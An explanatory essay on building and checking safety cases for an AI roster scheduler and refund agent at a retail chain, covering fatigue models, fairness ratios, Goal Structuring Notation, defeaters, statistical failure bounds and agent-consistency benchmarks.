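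*Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL 2.0)*, a European study by Aeschbach, Fischer and colleagues (2025), compared one model's predictions with aircrews' own ratings on a nine-point sleepiness scale, where 7 or more counts as high fatigue. The predictions and ratings mostly followed the same trends. After nine flights in a day, for example, the model predicted 6.5 and crews reported 5.9. But the model was tested under good conditions, because the researchers entered each person's actual sleep, while airlines normally use the model's estimate.

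That guess is the main reason a score that meets the threshold doesn't show that a person is rested. Suppose two shop assistants finish at 11 pm and start again at 10 am. Both have an 11-hour gap and get the same score. One lives above the shop and sleeps for eight hours. The other gets home at midnight, goes to bed at one and wakes at six with her baby. If she also has a second job, the model doesn't account for that either, and the scheduler's safety case doesn't cover it.

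Pel-Air, an Australian air ambulance operator, relied too heavily on such scores. Australia's transport accident investigators concluded that the company lacked the expertise to understand the model's limits and had too few other controls on working hours (ATSB, 2017). They were investigating a 2009 flight that reached Norfolk Island at night in low cloud, without enough fuel to go elsewhere. After four failed approaches, the crew ditched in the sea, according to the ATSB. The captain had slept for only three to three and a half hours, according to Australian Aviation's *Lethargic & Indifferent*. Australia's rail regulator passed the finding on to its own industry in ONRSR's *ATSB investigation report findings on use of bio-mathematical models of human fatigue* (2017).

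After the accident, Pel-Air began asking standby pilots about their recent sleep before giving them an unplanned charter flight. A shop manager could ask an assistant the same before offering a last-minute shift change, but the assistant will answer honestly only if saying they're too tired doesn't cost them a shift's pay.

### Measuring unequal shares

Stewart and colleagues list fairness among 14 qualities that an airline should check in its rosters, and define it as sharing work out equitably. Setting a measurable limit for fairness requires a quantity that can be calculated, and a common choice is the four-fifths ratio from US guidelines on hiring. This is the share of one group that gets a good outcome, divided by the same share in the group that does best. A result below 0.8 is a warning of possible discrimination, but not proof.

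Suppose 30 of 50 women get mostly daytime shifts over four weeks, compared with 40 of 50 men. The shares are 60% and 80%, and the ratio is 60/80 = 0.75. In a smaller comparison, 12 of 20 women and 16 of 20 men get mostly daytime shifts, which gives the same shares and the same ratio. Both results miss the limit, but chance could more easily explain the result from the smaller comparison.

A standard test divides the difference between the two shares by the amount that chance would typically produce:

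z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the share for everyone together, 70% in both cases. With 50 in each group, z is 0.20/0.092, or about 2.2. If the scheduler treated women and men alike, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. With 20 in each group, z is 0.20/0.145, or about 1.4, and such a difference would occur about 17% of the time. Only the comparison with 50 in each group is significant at the usual 5% level.

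The smaller comparison is realistic for a single shop, which has 40 hourly staff. The result means that the chain has too little data to judge the scheduler and should look at more shops. Adding more weeks of data helps less than one might expect, because the same 40 people tend to keep the same pattern.

Across the whole chain, a difference can be statistically significant even when the ratio is acceptable. With 1,200 women and 1,200 men, for example, shares of 76% and 80% differ significantly, although their ratio is 0.95. The chain should therefore report both the ratio and the significance of the difference. It should act on a low ratio when the groups are large enough, and look for an explanation when a difference is small but significant, such as more women asking for evenings.

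The ratio can also hide unfairness when nearly everyone gets the good outcome. If the refund agent pays 99.9% of valid claims from fluent writers of English and 99% from people writing in a second language, the ratio is 0.99, but the agent wrongly refuses the second-language writers ten times as often (1% against 0.1%). For rare harms, the retailer should compare the rates of harm instead.

The ratio's official status in the United States is uncertain. It comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind them, apparently as part of a move against claims over neutral rules that disadvantage a group. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would not change how other agencies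 use the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The chain can use the ratio as its own limit even if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines.

### Who decides that ten people a month is acceptable?

With 10,000 requests a month, even a wrongful refusal rate of 0.1% means that ten people a month do not get money the retailer owes them. Whoever sets the rate should see it as a number of people, along with what a lower rate would cost.

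Suppose the agent is unsure about 500 requests a month, worth $80 each on average, and gets all the others right. Of the 500, 100 are valid. If the agent refuses them all, it wrongly refuses those 100, which are 1% of all requests. If it pays them all, it refuses no valid requests, but the retailer pays out $32,000 on 400 invalid ones. The retailer could also have staff review the 500 requests at $5 each. If they recognise 90 of the 100 valid requests and reject all the invalid ones, the reviews cost $2,500 and return $7,200 to customers. Ten valid requests are still refused, or 0.1% of all requests, and the retailer could use that rate as its limit.

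A second review of the 410 remaining refusals would cost $2,050. If it caught nine of the last ten errors, customers would get another $720. The retailer may well think the review too expensive, though the ten customers may disagree. Under the "grossly disproportionate" test, a cost of less than three times the benefit does not clearly justify skipping the review.

The acceptable rate of wrongly refused refunds depends on how much weight customers' losses should get, which no calculation can settle. IATA makes a similar point about fatigue, saying that a risk that is acceptable for a crop-spraying pilot may be unacceptable on a large airliner. The retailer saves money on every refusal, valid or not, so it shouldn't set the rate alone. The person who owns the requirement shouldn't have a bonus that depends on keeping refunds low.

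Transport offers models for sharing the decision. US passenger railways must consult the employees whose schedules cross the fatigue threshold, and try in good faith to reach agreement with them. Employees who still disagree can send their objections to the regulator, which must consider them. easyJet's pilots could vote the new roster down even after the regulator had approved it. The chain could give its staff a similar say over rest and daytime shifts. Customers rarely have a union, but the retailer could publish the limit and ask a consumer organisation to comment on it. It should also apply the limit to each group of customers separately. If all ten wrongful refusals fell on the 2,000 requests from people writing in a second language, that group's rate would be 0.5%.

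The owner also has to decide in advance what happens when the agent exceeds the limit. For example, staff might take over all refusals until someone finds the cause. Ten wrongful refusals in a month is too low a trigger, because even if the agent's long-run rate were exactly 0.1%, chance alone would produce more than ten in about five months of the year. A trigger of 16 would cause a false alarm in only about one month in 20, though it would also take longer to detect a modest real increase.

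## Building the argument and looking for its gaps

The chain now has measurable limits for the scheduler but must still argue that the scheduler meets them. Authors usually set out such an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for these trees. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely used one. It has six main elements.

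| Element | Shape | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, which must be either true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that divides a goal into smaller goals |
| Solution | Circle | Evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes what a goal means |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the authors take to be true without showing it |
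| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a strategy or a limit |

An arrow with a solid head runs from a goal to whatever supports it. An arrow with a hollow head connects a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal means its support is unfinished.

A goal has to be a sentence that could turn out to be false. "The program blocks every roster with a short gap between shifts" can be a goal, because a single counterexample would refute it. "Rest periods" is a topic and "test the rest-period program" is a task, so neither can be a goal.

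Safety cases often leave out the reasoning between a claim and its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for advanced AI that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Without the reasoning, a reader cannot tell whether the tests covered everything the claim covers.

### A complete argument for the scheduler

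The outline below gives the whole argument for the optimiser version. Each indented item supports or explains the one above it. G stands for goal, S for strategy, C for context, A for assumption, J for justification and Sn for solution. The new limits, such as the 20% cap on cuts in hours, are invented. This is a first draft, and some of its claims will need to change after the search for gaps.

- G0: The scheduler is acceptably safe for writing weekly rosters for the chain's 60 shops.
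  - C1: The scope statement covers the hours people work, including managers' edits and later swaps, but not second jobs outside the chain.
  - C2: "Acceptably safe" means that every limit below holds and the head of operations has accepted the remaining risk in writing.
  - S1: Argue that the chain controls each of the five hazards, and that the list of hazards is complete enough.
    - J1: Each hazard needs different controls and different evidence.
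    - G1: Nobody works with less than 11 hours between shifts (H-1).
      - S2: Argue over published rosters and later changes, since every shift comes from one or the other.
        - A1: Shifts end when the roster says they do.
        - G1.1: The rest-period program blocks every roster with a short gap, counting all shops and the weeks on either side.
          - Sn1: A code review, and test results that include the Sunday closing shift.
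        - G1.2: The same program blocks every change that would leave a short gap.
          - Sn2: Test results from the screen where managers change shifts.
    - G2: No roster puts anyone's hours more than 20% below their average for the previous four weeks, unless they asked for fewer (H-2).
      - A2: Every shop can fill its roster within this limit.
      - Sn3: Tests of the optimiser's rule, using last year's sales.
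    - G3: Staff can work the shifts they get, and they hear about changes in time (H-3).
      - S3: Argue over the availability form, the manager's review and late changes.
        - G3.1: The scheduler never assigns a shift outside the hours that a person entered on the form.
          - A3: Staff keep their entries up to date.
          - Sn4: A comparison of every published roster with the form.
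        - G3.2: Managers correct any remaining clash before the roster goes out.
          - Sn5: Managers' approvals of the draft rosters.
        - G3.3: Nobody has to accept a change made less than seven days before a shift.
          - Sn6: The written policy, a log of refused changes, and an anonymous survey asking whether refusing had cost anyone shifts.
    - G4: Every shop has enough people for the work (H-4).
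      - S4: Argue over planned staffing and absences.
        - G4.1: The roster meets the forecast need, or the scheduler reports the empty shift.
          - A4: The forecast is rarely wrong by more than 10%.
          - Sn5b: Published rosters, and a year of forecasts compared with sales.
        - G4.2: When the rest rule blocks a change, the manager can call on standby staff.
          - Sn7: A log of blocked changes and how long each shift stayed empty.
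    - G5: Over four weeks, each group's chance of mostly daytime work, and of full hours, is at least 80% of the best-off group's (H-5).
      - C3: The groups are those that staff report on a voluntary form, by sex, age and ethnicity.
      - A5: The staff who leave the form blank get similar shifts to those who complete it.
      - Sn8: Monthly ratios for the whole chain, with group sizes.
    - G6: The list of hazards is complete enough.
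      - Sn9: The separate lists of two analysts, a review by hourly staff who work at two shops, and every complaint from a three-month trial, matched to a hazard.

Dividing the argument by hazard works only if the list of hazards leaves out nothing important. The outline therefore makes completeness a goal (G6) that needs evidence, rather than an assumption that nobody has to defend.

Most of this evidence will not exist when the chain writes the outline, so the outline also serves as a work plan. For example, G5 needs data on sex, age and ethnicity, which the chain may never have collected. If too few staff complete the form, the chain will have to withdraw the claim, even if the rosters are fair.

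### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim, or a step supporting it, might be false. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the support justifies the claim, even if the support is sound. An extension of GSN lets reviewers draw a defeater in the diagram as a goal that challenges another element.

To find defeaters, a reviewer can ask of each arrow whether the claim above it could be false even if everything below it is true. This test raises doubts about three claims in the scheduler's safety case.

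G1 is the claim that nobody works with less than 11 hours between shifts. But if a closing shift overruns, the real gap can fall below 11 hours, and the clocking-out record then rebuts G1. The program could not have prevented this because it checks planned times, on the assumption (A1) that they match the real ones. Two assistants might also swap shifts by text message without telling anybody else, so the program would never receive the change.

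The chain can fix the first problem by having the program recalculate the gap when someone clocks out late and prompt the manager to move the next start. Unrecorded swaps are harder to fix, because if the chain set the time clock to reject anyone not on the roster, there might be nobody to open the shop. So the chain has to weaken G1. The new claim is that no roster or recorded change includes a planned gap of less than 11 hours, and that the chain finds and investigates any shorter gap within a day. The evidence also has to change, because the chain now has to compare clocking records with rosters every day.

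G2 limits cuts in hours to 20% of a four-week average. If someone usually works 30 hours, the optimiser can cut this to 24. After four weeks at 24 hours, the average is also 24, so the optimiser can cut their hours to 19.2, and four weeks later to 15.4. By the ninth week, this person has lost almost half their income, and no roster has broken the rule. This is an undercutting defeater because G2 is still true but no longer shows that the chain controls the hazard of lost income.

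The chain can repair this by comparing each roster with a fixed figure for a person's usual hours, which changes only if that person agrees. February's fall from 200 shifts to 180 is still manageable, because 20 people can work five shifts and 20 can work four. But if a shop needed only 150 shifts, giving 40 people four each would be ten too many, and A2 would be false. The chain would then have to pay for hours it did not need, find volunteers or move people to other shops. It should decide which to do before a shortfall occurs, because otherwise somebody will probably switch the rule off.

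Claim G3.2 is that managers correct any remaining clashes, and the evidence is their approvals. But an approval shows only that a manager clicked a button. Managers have just seconds for each shift and may not know that an assistant's nursery has changed its hours. Better records of approvals would not help, so the chain should withdraw the claim.

Withdrawing this weak claim leaves a gap in G3, because the form catches only what staff have entered on it. Staff can currently only ask for changes, but the chain could give them a right to a different shift if they report a clash within three days. A log of these reports would be much better evidence than managers' approvals.

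Each repair to the argument must itself be checked for new defeaters. For instance, if a worker has the right to a different shift, someone else has to take the original one, perhaps at short notice. This search could continue indefinitely, but it can reasonably stop when new reviewers no longer find anything that changes a claim. The safety case should list any unanswered defeaters as part of the remaining risk.

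### Can a language model find the gaps?

Reviewing an argument takes time and expertise. Yu and colleagues report that a safety case for air traffic control may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The GSN standard uses a review method by Tim Kelly in which reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check that it follows the notation and is complete enough to understand, and finally try to defeat it. Reviewers faced with hundreds of pages may never reach that last step, and may comment mainly on the presentation.

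Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could take over some of this work. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed four published cases, one of them for a pump that gives patients painkillers. The researchers varied the instructions and repeated each test five times, which produced 960 reviews. With detailed instructions, the models usually gave clear explanations of the problems they found. DeepSeek-R1, for example, found that nothing supported the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with the risk of an overdose.

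That is useful, though a simple program could also list the goals with nothing beneath them. The models sometimes referred to parts of an argument that did not exist, and missed duplicate labels even when instructed to look for them. They also disagreed about quality, with agreement scores ranging from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

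Language models can also write defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined 171 of them from an earlier study of two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One defeater was that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single system to detect escaping particles. Two experts had rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their ratings of the "why" agreed for 42 of 75 cruise control defeaters (56%), slightly less than expected by chance.

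Rohlinger and colleagues responded by training a program to rate defeaters automatically, using cases on which the experts had agreed. It matched human ratings fairly well, with an average F1 score of 0.84 out of 1. But the program can only be as good as the judgements it imitates. Those judgements concern how well a defeater is written, so the program may give a high rating to a clear, specific defeater that is false and a low rating to a vague one that points to a fatal problem.

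Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. A chain could sensibly ask a current model for 50 possible defeaters, since bad ones are easy to discard. People who know the shops should then sort them. For example, shop assistants would know that they swap shifts by text message, but a model could only guess this because it isn't in the outline.

### Covering the whole system

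The scheduler's argument addresses one hazard at a time, so it leaves out some questions about the system as a whole. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, proposes a wider structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy, connects the ethical and technical claims, and builds on established safety engineering.

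The top level is an ethics argument, whose main claim is that the benefits, remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. Two of the supporting claims are that no group bears risk without any benefit, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

This exposes a weakness in the outline, because all the limits in G1 to G5 could hold and staff might still gain nothing. The scheduler cuts the chain's wage bill and saves managers the work of writing rosters, while hourly staff bear the risk of tiring shifts and short weeks. The chain would have to offer staff a benefit, such as longer notice or more choice of shifts, before it could make the top claim.

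The argument for the system sits below the ethics argument and covers safety both inside and outside the conditions the system's designers expected. The outline covers only the expected conditions. For example, if a flood closes a shop and 40 people need shifts elsewhere, the outline includes no claim about what the scheduler will do.

Habli and colleagues also stress that designers need to know how people actually work. They give the example of intensive care nurses, who should have a written prescription before giving a drug but sometimes start without one in an emergency. Software that required the prescription would stop them. Similarly, scheduling software that blocked every unusual shift swap could prevent a manager from keeping a shop open.

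The lowest level contains arguments for individual AI models, with separate forms for single-purpose and general-purpose trained models. If the chain trained its sales forecast on past data, the forecast would need the single-purpose form, with claims about the data and the errors. The optimiser needs neither form, because it follows written rules. A language-based scheduler would need the general-purpose form, including evidence from people who deliberately tried to make the model misbehave.

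BIG is a good way to find missing parts of an argument, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. E-LENS, the platform applied earlier to hiring software, is one attempt to provide such a method.

### Reusable types of claim

For their January 2026 framework, Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and sorted claims, arguments and evidence into types that authors can combine. Four kinds of claim are useful for the scheduler.

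| Kind of claim | Example | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | The scheduler is acceptably safe | Smaller claims that define "acceptably" |
| Marginal | Its rosters contain no more short gaps than those managers used to write | A fair comparison, and a reason to accept the old rosters |
| Constrained | It is safe for weekly rosters in the 60 shops | A way to detect when the conditions no longer hold |
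| Capability-limited | It cannot change contracts or pay | An inspection of its permissions, and attempts to get round them |

The types overlap, and Lee and colleagues do not expect authors to assign each claim to exactly one. Choosing a type is useful mainly because it shows authors what they still have to supply. In the studies they reviewed, authors often claimed that a system was no worse than an existing one without establishing whether the existing one was any good. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after launch.

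Templates can also make a weak argument look sound. In one of the framework's examples, a new language model scores as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety tests, and the stated conclusion is "Therefore, System X is considered safe and acceptable." This doesn't follow, because the new model might do a different job, with access to tools that make the same error more dangerous.

### A case study of government tenders

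Lee and colleagues tried their framework on a pilot system that helps a government evaluate bids from suppliers. Normally two people score each bid independently against criteria such as value for money and risk. If their scores differ, they discuss them or ask a third person to decide. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people. It received the bid and the scoring criteria but no past decisions, because it could have copied those and agreed with people without assessing the bid properly.

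Like many administrative decisions, a tender score has no correct answer to check against. The researchers therefore made a marginal claim, that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one on relevant measures. They defined the added risk as the difference between the two processes:

added risk = risk with one person and the AI − risk with two people

Risk was supposed to cover nine aspects, including fairness, privacy, security and cost. To compare the processes, the researchers created 200 artificial tenders. Pairs of people scored them, as did pairs made up of one person and the AI, all under the same rules. Average inconsistency was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person with the AI, so the added risk on this measure was −0.2 percentage points. The researchers had set a limit of 5% and concluded that the government could safely adopt the system, with continued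 monitoring.

The comparison is a sensible starting point, and leaving out past decisions removed an obvious source of false agreement. But several defeaters remain.

The case uses its 5% limit in two ways. The written argument applies it to the difference in inconsistency between the two processes, while the statistical test applies it to the new process's own inconsistency, which is 2.8%. Under the first reading, a person and the AI could reach 8% inconsistency, nearly three times the level for two people, and still pass. The current system passes under both readings, but a later version might not.

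Consistency also doesn't guarantee quality, since two reviewers who both prefer well-written bids from large firms will agree with each other and may both be wrong. The researchers also measured fairness and the quality of the written reasons but published no figures for either, so the published evidence supports only the part of the claim about consistency.

The most serious gap is that the trial differed from the intended use. In the trial, the person and the AI scored each tender independently, but in practice the AI is supposed to help the remaining reviewer by providing assessments and reasons. A reviewer who reads these first may go along with them, which would reduce inconsistency but remove the independent second opinion. The government could prevent this by hiding the AI's assessment until the reviewer has submitted a score.

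The old process is also a weak standard. The researchers did not argue separately for using it, because procurement policy already accepts it. That makes it legitimate, but nobody has shown that the supplier it scores highest is the best one. A marginal claim about rosters would have the same problem. Retail staff already commonly work a closing shift followed by an opening one, so a scheduler could match existing practice and still exhaust people.

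### A German proposal for auditing AI at work

Germany's labour ministry funded ExamAI, a research project on how to test and audit workplace AI, from March 2020 to November 2021. According to the German Informatics Society's *ExamAI*, the team studied eleven uses of AI, including factory robots, automated CV assessments and background checks on job applicants. The team proposed assurance cases as a basis for audits.

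*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why existing standards are not enough for AI. The standards assign each hazard a level, as in the carmakers' method, and list in tables the safety measures that each level requires. The measures are meant for software that people wrote line by line. Some, such as code reviews, reveal little about a model that learned its behaviour from data. The standards also don't specify how effective each measure is, so nobody can choose equally effective ones for AI.

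Models also fail too often to meet the target failure rates. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 uses. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at one in ten to one in 1,000. If such a model decided 10,000 refund requests a month, it would make ten to 1,000 mistakes, while the strictest level would allow at most one.

They propose instead that each company fit the argument to its own system. The company first shows that it has avoided using a learned model as far as reasonably practicable, and has limited the damage when the model is wrong, for example with a separate plausibility check. It then argues that it has reduced the chance of failure as far as practicable and that the remaining chance meets a numerical target. KANBrief's *Safety in AI systems* (2022) explains that these last two arguments are independent.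 A company may have done everything practicable and still have a system that is too dangerous to use.

The first step would be awkward for a chain that wanted the language-based scheduler, because an optimiser with an availability form can already write the rosters. The chain would have to explain what reading free-text messages adds and why that is worth the extra risk. One good reason might be that some staff struggle with forms.

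The team discussed the proposal with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, who raised several reservations. Two auditors could read the same case and disagree, because there are no objective criteria for accepting one. A full case also needs information from suppliers, who may want to keep it secret. Few people understand both safety engineering and machine learning. A checklist can also be faster and cheaper than a full case. *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen* (Beining, 2021), the project's policy paper on industry, adds that there is no model solution to copy and no agreement on how to structure a case for AI.

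Adler and Klaes recommend trial projects, support for writing standards, and closer cooperation between AI and safety specialists. KANBrief also advises regulators to specify the top-level claims and leave the details to companies. A law on rosters could require a claim that nobody works on too little rest, without prescribing the software that checks it.

These proposals deal mainly with machinery, where the harm is usually physical injury. In the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *KI Regulierung made in Europe*, Nikolas Becker of ExamAI suggests assurance cases for testing the safety and fairness of workplace AI, and a method in which people agree on acceptance tests before developers build the software. This method would suit hiring and rosters well, since staff and managers could agree on the 11-hour and four-fifths tests before the chain buys anything.

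### Do safety cases confirm what their authors already believe?

Whoever writes a safety case begins with the conclusion they want to reach. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that this encourages confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and pay less attention to evidence against it. Many of the people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case, for example, assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The chain's managers could easily make the same mistake after a year in which no complaints reached head office.

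Feakins and colleagues call such confirmatory cases "paper safety", and discuss a similar criticism of safety cases for advanced AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices from the beginning, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

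Starting early addresses part of the problem. If the chain writes its argument before buying software, it can make each claim, such as the one about rest, a condition of the purchase. If it starts after the purchase, it has a strong reason to argue that whatever the software does is good enough. An early argument can still be biased, but changing the design is cheaper at that stage.

Independent review is another remedy. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator, but no regulator approves safety cases for rosters, so the chain would have to choose and pay its own reviewer. That gives the reviewer a reason to be lenient. Letting staff representatives help choose the reviewer, and paying the same fee whatever the verdict, would weaken that incentive.

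Authors should also record their doubts. For each defeater, they can note who raised it, what the chain did about it and whether the doubt remains. A reviewer who finds no open doubts in a case covering 2,400 people should be suspicious. However, lawyers may worry about a document that lists known weaknesses, and authors may fill it with trivial defeaters that are easy to answer. A reviewer can check for trivial defeaters by counting how many led to a changed or withdrawn claim, as all three did in the scheduler's draft.

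These remedies are plausible, but there is little evidence that they, or safety cases in general, work. Habli and colleagues, who are among the method's leading supporters, acknowledge this criticism.

Reactor accidents are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison to show whether safety cases prevent them, but it would be easier to test whether safety cases help people find mistakes. Researchers could hide ten flaws in a scheduling system and give the same documents to several teams. Half of the teams would write and attack a safety case, while the others would spend the same number of hours on an ordinary risk review. If the first group found no more of the flaws than the second, a company would have good reason to choose the cheaper review.

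## Producing the evidence and calculating what it shows

The chain now has to produce the evidence listed in the scheduler's outline and calculate how strongly it supports each claim. The support is often weaker than it seems. For example, a year with no unsafe rosters is compatible with about 18 the next year.

### Six kinds of evidence

The kinds of evidence for a claim about software, such as "the program blocks every roster with a short gap", rank from strongest to weakest roughly as follows.

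| Evidence | What the company does | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | Shows by logic, or by checking every possible case, that a rule always holds | Whether it is the right rule, and whether the data are correct |
| Replay | Runs the system on past cases | How people would have reacted to different decisions |
| Simulation | Runs the system on invented cases | Whether real people behave like the simulated ones |
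| Trial beside human decisions | Lets the system decide live cases, while only the staff's decisions take effect | What happens once its decisions have consequences |
| Limited release | Uses the system in a few shops, or for a small share of requests | Rare failures, and shops unlike the chosen ones |
| Live monitoring | Records what happens in full use | Harm that nobody records |

A proof can take little computation. If shifts start and end on the quarter hour, two weeks contain 1,344 possible times. The chain can run the rest-period program on all of the roughly 1.8 million pairs of ending and starting times. If the program handles every pair correctly, the test proves it correct for all possible pairs.

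But the proof covers only the comparison of two times, not whether the program has a record of every shift. The property it proves can also be the wrong one. On the night the clocks go forward, a shift that ends at 10 pm and one that starts at 9 am are 10 hours apart, not 11. A program that subtracts one clock time from the other would accept this gap, and a tester who calculated the expected answers the same way wouldn't notice the error.

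For a claim about people, the order is almost the reverse. To find out how well staff would sleep on new rosters, the chain would have to try the rosters and ask them, as easyJet did, ideally in shops chosen at random, as in the Gap experiment. Neither a proof nor a replay of old rosters can show this.

Replay has a further weakness for refunds, because past decisions may be wrong. If the retailer scores the agent by how often it agrees with last year's staff, the agent loses marks for paying a claim that they wrongly refused. Experienced staff should decide a sample of old cases again without seeing the original outcome. They should do the same in a trial beside human decisions, and include requests on which the agent and the staff agree, because both can be wrong.

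The chain should also decide before a trial what result will count as a pass. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to full use. It adds that an agent acting alone needs to be more reliable than one whose work a person checks, so the refund agent should face a stricter test than the scheduler.

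### What a year without a failure shows

Suppose the chain replays 50 weeks of data from its 60 shops and finds no unsafe roster among the 3,000. If the true rate of unsafe rosters is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent rosters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of 3,000 rosters is unsafe, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe rosters is 0.1%, or about three a year. The true rate may well be lower, even zero, but if it were higher than 0.1%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of finding no unsafe rosters.

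This calculation treats every roster as new information. In fact, the weeks in one shop resemble each other, because the shop has much the same staff, contracts and manager throughout. Fifty good weeks in one shop therefore reveal less than one good week in each of 50 shops. A common correction is to calculate an effective sample size:

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of weeks per shop and ρ is the correlation between weeks in the same shop. A correlation of 0 means that one week's result doesn't help predict the others, and 1 means that all of a shop's weeks turn out the same. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample is 3,000/5.9, or about 508. The bound rises to 0.6%, or about 18 unsafe rosters a year.

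The chain can't estimate ρ from a clean record, which has no failures to compare. It could instead measure how strongly a more common event, such as a gap of under 12 hours, clusters by shop. A value of 0.1 is not extreme. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within groups of closely related questions put to language models. With ρ = 0.2, the scheduler's bound would be about 1.1%.

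The correction is also an approximation. A standard model in which each shop has its own fixed failure rate (the beta-binomial) gives a bound of about 0.3% for ρ = 0.1, so 0.6% is the more cautious figure. The safety case should state which method it uses.

All these bounds rest on four assumptions:

- The scheduler, its rules and its data stay as they were in the test.
- Next year's weeks resemble last year's.
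- Whoever checks the rosters recognises every unsafe one.
- A failure in one shop does not make a failure in another more likely.

The last assumption is the weakest, because all 60 shops use the same software. If the program mishandles the clock change, it does so in every shop on the same weekend. The 3,000 rosters include at most one such weekend per shop, and none if it fell in the two weeks the chain left out. In the extreme case where all shops pass or fail together, the chain has only 50 independent observations and the bound is 5.8%. Simulating one clock change would reveal this kind of fault faster than replaying more rosters.

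### How many refusals to check

The same arithmetic shows that reviewing 50 refused refunds a month is not enough for a retailer to confirm that its agent stays within the limit of ten wrongful refusals a month. The agent refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly requests, so the limit is 1% of refusals. If a month's review finds no mistakes, the upper bound on the rate of wrongful refusals is 5.8%, so the agent could still be wrongly refusing 58 people a month, nearly six times the limit.

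If the retailer has checked 300 refusals after six months and found none wrongful, the upper bound on the share of refusals that are wrongful falls to 1%. This assumes that the retailer picked the refusals at random and that the agent did not change. If the retailer sampled from all requests instead, it would need about 3,000 checks to reach the same conclusion, because nine requests in ten end in payment and cannot be wrongful refusals.

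One wrongful refusal among the 300 checks raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the retailer would need about 470 checks in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1%. Even an agent that wrongly refuses only half as many people as the limit allows has just a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without a mistake. The retailer should therefore plan for a larger sample that allows a few mistakes, and fix its size before looking at any results so that it isn't tempted to stop as soon as the figures look good.

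### Succeeding every time

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so an agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time. Researchers measure this consistency by running each task several times and calculating the share of tasks on which every run succeeds.

Agents with the same average accuracy can differ in the share of tasks on which they succeed eight times in a row. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on every run of every task, that share is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Another agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 90% chance on each run of the rest also averages 95%, but its share is (1 + 0.9⁸)/2, or 72%. An agent that always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the others would have a share of 95% for any number of runs.

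Consistent failures like these are the easiest to find, because the same tasks fail in every test. They can also be the worst for customers, because someone who makes one of the requests that fail will get the wrong answer however many times she tries. The agent that fails at random would probably pay her on the second attempt.

Most customers ask only once, so average accuracy still determines how many get a wrong decision. Consistency matters when two people make identical claims and only one gets paid, or when customers who know to ask again do better than those who accept a refusal. It also affects testing, because an agent with a 90% chance of handling a dangerous case correctly will probably pass a single test. Running the case eight times gives a 57% chance of seeing at least one failure.

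### How customer-service agents score

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench. A language model plays a customer of an airline or shop, and the agent looks up records, follows a policy and makes changes. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between 2024 and mid-2026 on the airline tasks, five times each. Accuracy rose quickly over that period, but consistency improved little. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

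The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. According to *Benchmark*, Princeton's results page for the test, some answer keys required flight cancellations that the policy did not allow, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed those tasks.

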